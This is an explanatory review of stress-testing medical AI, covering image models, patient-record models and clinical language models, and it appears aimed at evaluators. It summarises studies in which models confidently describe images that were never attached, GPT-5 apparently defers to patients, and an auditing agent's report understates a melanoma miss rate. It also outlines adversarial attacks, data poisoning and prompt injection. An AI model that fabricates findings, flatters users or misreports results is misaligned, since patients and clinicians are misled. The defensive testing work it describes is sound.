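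According to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), turning the Atlas images upside down raised a bone age AI's average error from 6.9 months to 45.2 months.

Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, classify a child's development as delayed or advanced if it is more than two standard deviations from the norm for the child's age, and as normal otherwise. An error is clinically significant if it would change the diagnosis. Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, had already found such errors in 194 (16%) of the unaltered Atlas images.

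This study's often-quoted figure of 57% is the share of alterations tried on the Atlas for which the rate of clinically significant errors differed significantly from the rate on unaltered images. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* misreports it as the share of interpretations of Atlas images with such errors. That reading is also hard to reconcile with the result for upside-down images, which had only 30% more of these errors than the originals.

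Even the correct figure is a poor measure of risk to patients. It would fall if the testers added milder alterations, and with 1,202 images a small change can be statistically significant. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the work, acknowledged that some alterations were extreme, though she said that rotated images weren't uncommon in practice. According to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the published paper, the researchers only spot-checked the altered images.

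Later bone-age models have done better on such tests. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) reports an average error of 5.6 months on altered images, compared with 6.8 months for the competition winner. However, the developers trained and tested their model with the same alterations, so the result doesn't show how it would handle others. *A developmental stage-aware graph transformer framework for automated bone-age assessment* reports no significant loss in performance under 11 of 16 alterations, but performance did drop significantly under the other five.

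### Counterfactual images

A new scanner may change contrast, noise and texture together, and by different amounts in different patients, so darkening every image equally imitates the change poorly. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead generate the image the same patient might have had on another scanner.

Their generator treats an image x as the result of the scanner type s and everything else about that patient's image, z:

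x = g(s, z)

The generator estimates z from the real image and its scanner type, replaces s with the new scanner s′, and computes x′ = g(s′, z). Keeping z the same is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy. As a simplified example, suppose each image is a single brightness value. Average brightness is 100 on scanner A and 130 on scanner B, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. An image with a brightness of 110 on A is one standard deviation above average, so z = 1 and its counterfactual on B has a brightness of 150. Adding only the difference in averages, 30, would have given 140.

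The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one manufacturer, or from patients of one recorded sex. They measured how performance changed on counterfactual images, on images with simple alterations such as higher contrast, and on real images from the other manufacturer or sex, matched for age and pneumonia. They also trained networks to grade breast density on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on three others. The table compares the predicted and real changes in performance.

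| Change | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Counterfactual images predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

Counterfactual images were clearly better overall than simple alterations at estimating performance loss, but on mammograms they underestimated the loss on one scanner almost as badly. The study also measured performance with summaries across all thresholds, so a hospital would still have to count how many predictions flip at its own threshold.

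Despite the correlation of 0.93, the experiment offers little evidence that the method can pick the network that will cope best with a given scanner. The correlation comes from 18 networks, nine for each direction of the scanner change. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and predicting that difference is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of results, was only 0.49. If performance changed in the same direction for all the networks in each group, correctly separating the two groups would alone give a τ of about 0.53. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, so the method may distinguish between networks to some extent there.

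### When generated images mislead

The generator was trained on images from the target scanners, although without diagnoses. A hospital therefore needs a collection of such images before it can run the test, and can't simulate a scanner that nobody has used. Stammel and colleagues list evaluation by radiologists as future work.

An image generator could also alter signs of disease by accident. In the chest X-ray test data, 6.1% of images from one manufacturer showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% from the other. A generator that isn't given the diagnosis might learn faint signs of pneumonia as part of a scanner's typical appearance, and add or remove them when it changes the scanner. The original diagnosis would then be wrong for the new image. Changing the recorded sex carries a similar risk, because X-rays of men and women may differ in how staff took them as well as in anatomy.

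A tester can check for such problems in several ways:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Generate the image for the scanner that really took it | The model's decision changes, although nothing should have |
| Change the scanner type and then change it back | The original image does not return |
| Have radiologists read real and generated images without knowing which is which | A finding appears or disappears |
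| Apply a network that recognises scanners | It does not identify the intended scanner |
| Image a few volunteers or a test object on both machines | The real difference is larger or of another kind |
| Test a small labelled sample from the new scanner | Real performance moves the other way |

The check in the top row also gives a baseline. If 3% of decisions flip when the scanner stays the same, the generator causes those flips, and a 4% rate after a change of scanner is very little evidence that the model is sensitive to the scanner.

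### An agent that selects the tests

Choosing suitable alterations takes expertise that many hospitals lack. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program that uses a large language model to choose them. The user answers questions about the clinical model's task and where it will be used, for example on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. Two instances of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 alterations to apply. Ordinary software runs the test, by default on 10% of the images, and the language model writes a report. An audit takes under ten minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50.

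In one audit of a melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness reduced sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, which means the model missed 41% of melanomas in the unaltered images and 53% in the altered ones. The written report understated this, warning that the model would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. Someone should therefore check the report's conclusions against the numbers.

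Kuhn and Buettner also retrained networks with the alterations that ModelAuditor recommended, then tested them on real images from other hospitals or clinics. They compared these networks with ones trained on unaltered images and ones trained with AutoAugment, a generic set of alterations. The table gives the results for two of the four network designs they used.

| Task and measure | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor |
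|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue slides, balanced accuracy | ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| | Vision transformer | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | ResNet-50 | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| | Vision transformer | 0.718 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Skin lesions, AUC | ResNet-50 | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| | Vision transformer | 0.801 | 0.685 | 0.802 |

On tissue slides, where laboratories stain samples differently, the recommended alterations helped considerably, which is indirect evidence that they resembled the real differences between hospitals. On chest X-rays, AutoAugment did almost as well as the recommended alterations, so nearly all of the gain came from using any alterations at all. Kuhn and Buettner say that retraining recovered 15% to 25% of the lost performance, but their detailed results vary much more, with a recovery of about 70% for ResNet-50 on tissue slides.

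### Patient records and laboratory values

When altering patient records, the tester must decide whether each alteration represents a measurement error or a real change in the patient. If a new analyser reads 10% too high, the decision should stay the same because the patient hasn't changed. A real rise of 15 mmHg in her blood pressure may change her risk, often in a direction a clinician can predict.

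To simulate a laboratory shift, the tester scales the laboratory values by the measured difference between the two analysers. Suppose the predicted odds of disease are proportional to a blood marker, and the operating threshold is 10%. A reading that is 10% too high raises the odds by 10%, which moves every patient with a score between about 9.2% and 10% over the threshold. If the density of scores near the threshold is 4, as in the earlier example, the model will flag about another 3% of all patients.

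Testers should delete values in a realistic pattern. If the new hospital measures lactate in one patient in five, deleting 80% of the values at random would be misleading, because doctors there probably still test the sickest patients. The tester should keep those patients' values and delete most of the others. Deletion can't simulate a hospital that measures lactate more often, because the tester would have to invent results for patients who were never tested.

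To test how a model handles units, a tester can submit a glucose value in mmol/l to a model that expects mg/dl and check that the software converts or rejects it. Rejection is the best result. If the software scores the unconverted value, it fails the test, even if the score looks plausible and falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Metamorphic testing alters patient data to represent real changes in the patient. The tester states a rule, such as that higher blood pressure should not lower the predicted risk of heart disease, and counts the patients for whom the model breaks it. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) describes a pilot study on 303 heart patients, 61 of them in the test set. The alterations included adding five years to age, 15 mmHg to blood pressure and 30 mg/dl to cholesterol.

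To see whether such a test can detect faults that the AUC misses, the researchers reversed the sign of blood pressure in the training and test data and retrained the models. In a logistic regression, this only reverses the sign of one weight, so every prediction and the AUC stay the same. But if a tester raises the model's blood pressure input by 15, the predicted risk moves in the wrong direction. The fault would harm patients once the hospital's software supplied values with the correct sign.

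The rules need clinical judgement, because in intensive care a rise from a dangerously low blood pressure is an improvement. The pilot had only 61 test patients, so each violation changes the violation rate by 1.6 percentage points. It can therefore show that the method works in principle, but not how often real models break such rules.

### Do the results predict performance at a real hospital?

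Most direct evidence on whether performance on artificially altered images predicts performance under real-world shifts comes from outside medicine, and it conflicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial alterations at most weakly predicted robustness to natural differences between sets of photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between average performance on artificially altered images and performance in real conditions such as fog, snow and darkness.

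The newer result may partly reflect the decision to correlate performance itself, because a generally better network will tend to do well on both kinds of image, even if the alterations look nothing like real weather. The strong correlation also applies to an average over many alterations. In a closely related analysis, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found only weak correlations for artificial brightness and fog individually, but a strong one for snow. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also argues that the choice of alterations matters, and offers a method for selecting more predictive ones.

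Stammel and colleagues found that simple alterations mostly underestimated the real loss in performance, which suggests that passing a brightness or contrast test is weak evidence that a model will work on a new scanner. The evidence is even weaker if the developers trained the model on the same alterations.

A model can also pass because the tester never altered the feature it relies on. In the earlier X-ray marker example, darkening or slightly blurring every film would leave the marker visible, and the model would keep making the same decisions. Only moving or swapping the marker would expose the shortcut. Altering the inputs cannot show how a model will perform when the hospital defines the disease differently or treats it better.

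Failing a stress test is stronger evidence than passing one, provided that the alteration occurs at the hospital, is realistic in size and doesn't change the diagnosis. The tester has then seen the model make wrong decisions on the kind of input that clinicians will submit. The harm depends on how often the alteration occurs. If one X-ray in 200 arrives upside down and the model gets half of those wrong, the fault affects one patient in 400, and software that checks the orientation could prevent most of these errors. Frequency also explains how the bone-age network could pass external validation and still fail the stress test, since both collections consisted of carefully selected images.

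A model may do worse on real data, as a stress test predicted, but for a different reason. ModelAuditor had flagged the melanoma classifier as sensitive to lighting and framing, and the classifier's AUC was more than 15% lower on photographs from other hospitals. Those photographs differed in lighting and framing but also showed different patients, so the drop doesn't establish how much the lighting contributed.

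Developers with labelled data from several hospitals can measure how accurate their stress test is. They leave out one hospital at a time, as in internal-external cross-validation, and compare the number of wrong decisions the test predicts there with the actual number. The differences across hospitals give the test's typical prediction error. If the test predicts that a model will lose two percentage points of sensitivity but is typically wrong by five, it can't show that the loss will be less than three.

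## Stress tests for language models and models that read images and text

A language model that advises patients replies in sentences, without a risk score or an operating threshold, so a tester can't measure how close a patient is to the decision boundary. The tester can instead change the patient's message and see whether the advice changes.

### From an answer to a decision

The tester first sorts the possible answers into categories that matter to the patient, such as emergency care now, an appointment today, or care at home. Suppose a model's advice changes from an appointment to emergency care when a patient with a tight chest adds that the pain has spread to her left arm. The decision boundary lies between those two messages, and the change is medically reasonable. If correcting a typo had the same effect, the model would be unstable.

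Testers often use a second language model as the judge that assigns each answer to a category. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 medical scenarios, with GPT-5 as both the judge and one of the models tested. Clinicians checked about 10% of the answers and found that the judge scored sympathetic replies too high when they left out a necessary safety step. The study comes from a vendor, John Snow Labs, so its ranking of models deserves little weight. Its results still show why averages are not enough, since Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

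### Random variation and changed prompts

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same message can produce different advice. Repeat-run variability is how often the decision differs between runs on the same input. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the original and altered inputs produce different decisions. Paraphrase consistency is the share of paraphrases that leave the decision unchanged.

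Suppose a model recommends emergency care in 16 of 20 runs on one message and in 10 of 20 runs on a reworded version. If these shares, 80% and 50%, are the true rates, the chance that two runs disagree is:

| Runs compared | Chance of different advice |
|---|---|
| Original and original | 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 32% |
| Reworded and reworded | 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 50% |
| Original and reworded | 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 50% |

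A tester who ran each version once would see a flip half the time and might blame the wording, though the flip rate would be 32% even if the rewording had no effect. The fall in emergency advice from 80% to 50% shows the effect of the wording more clearly. With 20 runs of each version, the margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 28 points, so testers need more runs or many different cases.

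Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 the model chooses the most likely word each time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that testers still need repeat runs at this setting. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding can vary with the number of requests a server processes together. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites research that traces part of the variation between runs to this rounding. It also points out that medical repeat-run studies have mostly compared answers. If an agent can order tests or drugs, testers should also compare its orders and doses.

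Random variation can also affect the average score on a whole test. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) ran models three times on the same questions and scored how well they supported clinical claims with quotations. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 36.4, 40.6 and 40.6. So a five-point change after one run with a new prompt could be chance.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

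A paraphrase test is valid only if the rewording keeps the medical meaning. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" score as similar on many automatic measures. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) instead used three models that classify whether one text implies another, and kept a rewording only if at least two found that it and the original implied each other. After further checks by language models and a clinician, 1,761 of 2,000 rewordings remained.

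The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 medical questions. They took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the multiple-choice options, so random sampling didn't affect the comparison. Depending on the model and the question set, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, the model answered at least one version correctly and another incorrectly. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language caused the most instability, while spelling out abbreviations had little effect. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their stability, so a hospital can't rely on it to find unstable answers.

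The flip rate alone doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of alteration. Accuracy fell by six percentage points for Qwen and eight for GPT, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another.

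### The Illusion of Readiness tests

For a model that reads images and text, testers also need to know whether it uses the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case with one or more images. The Microsoft researchers ran five tests that count towards a robustness score:

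1. Remove the images from 743 *NEJM* and 1,141 *JAMA* questions.
2. Remove the images from 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed require them.
3. Reorder the answer options of those 175 questions.
4. Replace one to four of the wrong options with irrelevant ones, or replace one with "Unknown".
5. Swap the image in 40 questions for one that makes a different option correct.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the main changes. It omits DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with images.

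| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM*, no image | 81 → 68 | 80 → 65 | 81 → 67 | 76 → 66 | 67 → 37 |
| *JAMA*, no image | 87 → 83 | 85 → 75 | 85 → 83 | 80 → 78 | 70 → 69 |
| Image-dependent questions, no image | 66 → 38 | 67 → 37 | 62 → 38 | 59 → 34 | 46 → 3 |
| No image, options reordered | 38 → 32 | 37 → 33 | 38 → 31 | 34 → 34 | 3 → 1 |
| No image, four wrong options replaced | 38 → 20 | 37 → 17 | 38 → 20 | 34 → 17 | 3 → 2 |
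| With image, four wrong options replaced | 66 → 91 | 67 → 93 | 62 → 89 | 59 → 85 | 46 → 84 |
| Image swapped | 83 → 52 | 81 → 48 | 77 → 53 | 72 → 38 | 37 → 42 |

Random guessing would give 20% on the image-dependent questions, but four of the models did clearly better without the images, so they must have used other clues. Their accuracy fell to about 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options, which suggests that the clues were in the combination of options. The models may have seen these public questions during training. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it often refused to answer without the image, which is the safer response.

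The evidence from reordering is weaker. After reordering, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right without images, but eight more right with them. Gu and colleagues say the gain may be due to chance, and the loss could be too.

The image-swap results are better for the models than the falls in accuracy suggest. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and been wrong on almost every question it had got right before. GPT-5 was right 52% of the time after the swap, so it used the image for many questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

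### How the robustness score works

Each test gives a fragility value fᵢ between 0 and 1. The robustness score is

R = (1/5) · Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ)

With accuracy as a fraction, and negative differences counted as zero, the fragility values are:

- f₁, the loss of accuracy without images, averaged over all *NEJM* and *JAMA* questions
- f₂, accuracy above chance without images on the image-dependent questions, or (accuracy − 0.2)/0.8
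- f₃, the loss of accuracy without images when the options are reordered
- f₄, a weighted sum for replaced options: 0.5 times the loss without images and 0.3 times the gain with images when all four wrong options are replaced, plus 0.2 times the gain without images from adding "Unknown"
- f₅, the loss of accuracy after the image swap

For GPT-5, the five values are about 0.07, 0.22, 0.06, 0.17 and 0.32. Their average is 0.17, so its robustness score is 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.95 for GPT-4o, the least accurate model in the table. Its refusals reduced f₂ to zero, and its accuracy on the 40 swap questions started so low that it could not fall much.

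The score also penalises correct behaviour. A model that relies on the image should lose accuracy without it, but f₁ counts this loss as fragility. Easier answer options should improve any competent model's accuracy, and f₄ counts that gain as fragility too. The separate test results are therefore more useful than the score.

### Missing images in newer models

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose missing scans and photographs, Gemini 3 Pro often named serious conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore lead to a false emergency. A hospital can easily test for this by sending requests without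 the image and checking that the model prompts the user to attach it.

Four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, on average, when the researchers removed the images from six standard question sets. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same set, it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. The questions are therefore a flawed test of radiological skill, since a model can score well on them without seeing the X-rays.

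To measure image reading more fairly, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a set of microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But this method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly, and it keeps those where the text points to a wrong answer. The result is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it probably understates how well GPT-5.1 reads images. Asadi and colleagues advise using the remaining questions only to compare those three models.

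### Cases with added narrative load

Exam questions present a patient's history in an orderly way, but patients often don't. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, wrote 240 cases and compared models' answers to a clean version and an altered version of each. Each of six alterations applied to 40 cases:

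| Alteration | Example | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | The patient mentions a lost insurance card | Medical facts extracted |
| Everyday language | "Throwing up blood" replaces the clinical term | Whether the model identifies the most urgent problem |
| Contradiction | The patient denies drinking, but blood tests suggest alcohol damage | Whether the model's judgement is correct |
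| Emotional language | The patient says she is terrified | Medical facts extracted |
| Jumbled order | Last night's symptoms come before last week's | Medical facts extracted |
| Different demographics | Sex, age or place of residence changes | Whether the model extracts the same facts |

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of two clinicians on a sample. All seven models extracted more than 92% of the facts from the clean cases in the irrelevant-detail test, but their results differed much more on the altered cases. The next table shows the results for contradictions as numbers of cases out of 40.

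| Model | Correct, clean | Became wrong | Became correct | Correct, altered | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 | 27% |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 50% |

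The flip rate here is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. It ignores answers that became correct, so it makes GPT-5 look worse than its net loss of four cases does. That loss is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 defers to patients because it was trained to be agreeable, but they didn't test this explanation.

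### When a model only looks stable

The compressed Qwen3-32B, which stores its weights with less precision to save memory, had the lowest flip rate in the table but did poorly at extracting facts from the altered cases. Shen and colleagues conclude that its answers looked stable because it missed the added information. They compare this to advanced cirrhosis, in which liver enzymes in the blood can return to normal because few liver cells are left to release them.

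The principle is sound, since a model that sends every patient to the emergency department has a flip rate of zero. The evidence that this happened to the compressed model is less convincing. Its judgement was still correct in 37 of the 40 contradictory cases, and a model can list facts badly but still reach the right conclusion.

The fact-extraction scores are hard to interpret. Each score is the share of the case's facts that the model found, multiplied by the share of its extracted facts that were correct, and divided by the logarithm of the answer's length. Under the published formula, a 100-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) can score at most 0.5, but the paper reports averages as high as 6.53. A scaling factor missing from the formula could explain the difference.

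The study also lacks a full-precision version of the same model for comparison. Alkaeed and colleagues made that comparison for eight smaller models and found mostly small effects on stability. Compression raised the share of questions that models answered sometimes right and sometimes wrong by as much as eight percentage points in some tests, but lowered it by seven in another.

A tester can detect false stability by including changes that should alter the advice. If a model doesn't give emergency advice when the tester adds crushing chest pain to a message about a sore knee, its low flip rate on harmless rewordings isn't reassuring.

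### Medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on specialised data, here medical questions and conversations. Shen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than the original in most of their tests. On contradictions, 14 of its 28 correct answers became wrong, compared with 9 of 33 for the original. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. The fine-tuned model also extracted noticeably different facts in 13 of 40 demographic pairs, while the original did so in 6. But in the example pair they published, the second patient also complains of itchy feet and describes milder chest symptoms, so demographics may not explain the whole difference.

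Alkaeed and colleagues compared several medical models with general models of the same family and size. Most differences in stability were not statistically significant, and some favored the medical model while others favored the general one. Rewording a question is a different test from adding a contradiction, but one fine-tuned model's poor result isn't enough evidence that medical fine-tuning generally reduces stability. Hospitals also can't assume that a medical model will be more stable than a general one.

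### Do these results apply to current models?

The missing-image and narrative-load studies tested models available by January 2026. No one seems to have repeated either study on models released later in 2026, so these results don't show whether current systems have the same faults. The repeat runs of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 cover newer models, but they measure random variation, not the effect of a missing image or a changed story.

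Other studies suggest that some changes affect stronger models less. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which didn't use medical cases, the stronger models handled rewording well, but other failures remained. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that wording affected every model family it tested, with much larger effects in weaker open models. These results are reasons to expect some improvement, but a hospital still has to test the version it plans to use.

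### Are the tests fair?

One objection to exam-style tests is that they hide what models would do in a conversation. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined 720 free-text answers to triage questions. About 60% made the advice depend on missing information, such as a blood glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. For one patient with symptoms of a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models recommended same-day care, or the emergency department if test results were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they recorded same-day care instead of emergency care. This is good evidence that the format can exaggerate failure, but it doesn't establish that patients would follow the conditional advice correctly.

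Tests on incomplete cases may also overstate how much the order of information matters. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), jumbling the order lowered a Claude model's score by 0.124 early in the case, but by only 0.025 once the model had the full case. The smaller drop could be due to chance. The early drop would still matter in an emergency department, where staff may have to act before they have all the information.

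*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gave doctors and models the same altered triage cases, then kept only those in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. This filter addresses defenders' point that doctors also change their answers when a case is worded differently. In the remaining cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points on whether the patient should see a clinician and 19.5 on whether to order a test or referral. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.3 and 15.6 points, respectively.

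These losses are hard to explain as reasonable responses to new medical information, but they don't prove that the models are less consistent than individual doctors. The researchers selected cases in which the doctors' majority answer stayed the same, which can happen even when several doctors in the majority change their minds. It would be fairer to compare one doctor's repeated answers with one model's. Both models are also relatively small and older than the leading systems.

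### Robustness specifications

The objection that tests are unrealistic is partly a reason to choose tests that suit the task. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each application have a robustness specification. It lists the situations the model must handle, based on what is likely to go wrong in use and which aspect of performance needs protection. For a patient-record model, for example, testers would try realistic misspellings of drug names before random changes to letters.

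A review of more than 50 biomedical foundation models found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites, and 5.9% on data with a known shift.

Their example specifications cover a pharmacy chatbot and a program that drafts MRI reports. The MRI program would have to handle scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults and images that aren't MRI scans. The examples don't include pass marks, so a hospital would have to add them. For the pharmacy chatbot, it could write:

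| Situation | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and typos | Run original and altered questions ten times each | The rate of each type of advice changes by at most 2 percentage points |
| Missing information | Delete the patient's age or current medicines where they matter | The chatbot asks for them or refuses in at least 99% of cases |
| Drug interactions | Add a medicine that makes the usual advice unsafe | The advice changes in at least 99% of cases |
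| Non-existent drugs | Ask for the dose of an invented drug | The chatbot gives no dose in at least 99% of cases |

The drug-interaction test also catches chatbots whose answers stay stable only because they ignore new information. A specification can include deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the input, but these attacks need different tests.

A 99% pass mark requires a large test. Even if the chatbot makes no errors, the tester needs about 300 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Running 30 cases ten times each can't replace them, because the repeats show how much the answers vary on those 30 cases but not how the chatbot handles other patients.

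## Testing against deliberate manipulation

Some people have reasons to make a clinical model produce wrong results. A clinic could alter a scan so that an insurer's software approves a profitable operation. A patient might want a prescription that the model would refuse, or want to hide a condition that would disqualify him from driving. Criminals could sabotage a hospital's models to extort money. Anyone who can add to the training data could introduce a fault that appears only after the model is in use.

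In an early paper on the problem in medicine, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) carried out highly successful attacks on classifiers from three clinical domains, both with full knowledge of the model and without access to its internal workings. They also argued that medicine may be unusually vulnerable because the health-care economy creates incentives for fraud and medical systems have technical weaknesses.

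### The threats in the FDA's draft guidance

Section XII of the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, lists seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. For each risk, the table adds an example of a motive and the access an attacker would need.

| Threat | Possible motive | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: false or altered training data | A seller wants a model to recommend its product | A way to add training data, such as publishing web pages |
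| Model evasion: inputs altered to cause a wrong classification | A clinic wants payment for a needless procedure | Control of the image or record |
| Model inversion or stealing: inferring a model's details or copying it | A fraudster wants a copy to practise on | Permission to send many queries |
| Data leakage: exposure of training or patient data | A criminal wants records to sell | A weakness in the system |
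| Overfitting: a model that copes badly with modified patient data | A saboteur wants it to fail on new patients | The training process |
| Model bias: errors concentrated in one group | A payer wants fewer approvals for costly patients | Training or fine-tuning data |
| Performance drift: inputs that shift slightly over time | A saboteur wants errors that look like ordinary drift | Lasting access to the data feed |

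Section XII doesn't mention prompt injection, which resembles model evasion. The draft recommends at least malformed-input (fuzz) testing and penetration testing. In a fuzz test, the tester submits invalid input, such as a damaged file or letters in a number field, and checks that the software rejects it. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the system. A model can pass both tests and still misclassify a well-formed image that someone has carefully altered.

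*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2, 2026, that the agency planned to finalize the draft in the coming fiscal year.

### Why tolerance of random noise is not enough

Suppose an X-ray has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. A model multiplies every brightness by a weight, either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.005, about one grey level in 256, which nobody would see. If he brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, all the changes push the score the same way, and it rises by

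10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5

If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical movement is then

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005

Suppose the score is the log-odds of disease, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the operating threshold is a predicted risk of 10%. The attacker can push any patient with a predicted risk between 6.3% and 10% over the threshold, and can reverse the changes to push anyone between 10% and 15.5% below it. Random noise typically moves a 10% risk by less than 0.05 percentage points. Its effect on the score would have to be 100 times its typical size to match the attack, so no realistic number of noise tests would reveal the weakness.

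If a model weights its n inputs equally, the worst change moves the score √n times as far as a typical random change of the same size. For nine inputs, the number ADNEX uses, the factor is only three. To change such a model's decision, a fraudster would usually have to falsify a blood value or a diameter by an amount that a colleague could notice.

Neural networks often behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can use the scores the model returns to estimate which small change would most increase its error, or work this out on a similar model of their own.

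### Three measures and what they guarantee

A patient's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to her inputs that would flip the decision. If size means the largest change to any one input, the distance in the linear model is

distance = |s − t| / Σ|wᵢ|

where s is her score, t the threshold on the same scale and wᵢ the weights. The weights in the example add up to 100, ignoring signs, so a patient whose score is 0.2 below the threshold is 0.002 from the boundary. No smaller change can flip her decision.

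Researchers usually can't calculate this distance exactly for a large neural network. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.003, the distance is at most 0.003, but a failed attack of that size doesn't prove that the distance is larger, because a better attack might have worked.

Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly both on the original input and after any change to it of size ε or less. A certified radius is a size below which a mathematical proof shows that no change to a given patient's input can alter the model's classification. It is a lower limit on the distance from that input to the model's decision boundary.

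Suppose a model classifies 180 of 200 patients correctly. An attack with changes up to ε flips 50 of those 180, leaving 130. The developer can prove for 100 of those 130 that no change up to ε would alter the classification. Robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 65%. The 65% figure alone shows only how well the model withstands this one attack, and a stronger attack could lower it.

A tester can check that the attack works by allowing changes large enough to turn every image a uniform grey. Such an image contains no diagnostic information, so an attack that still leaves most decisions correct is faulty.

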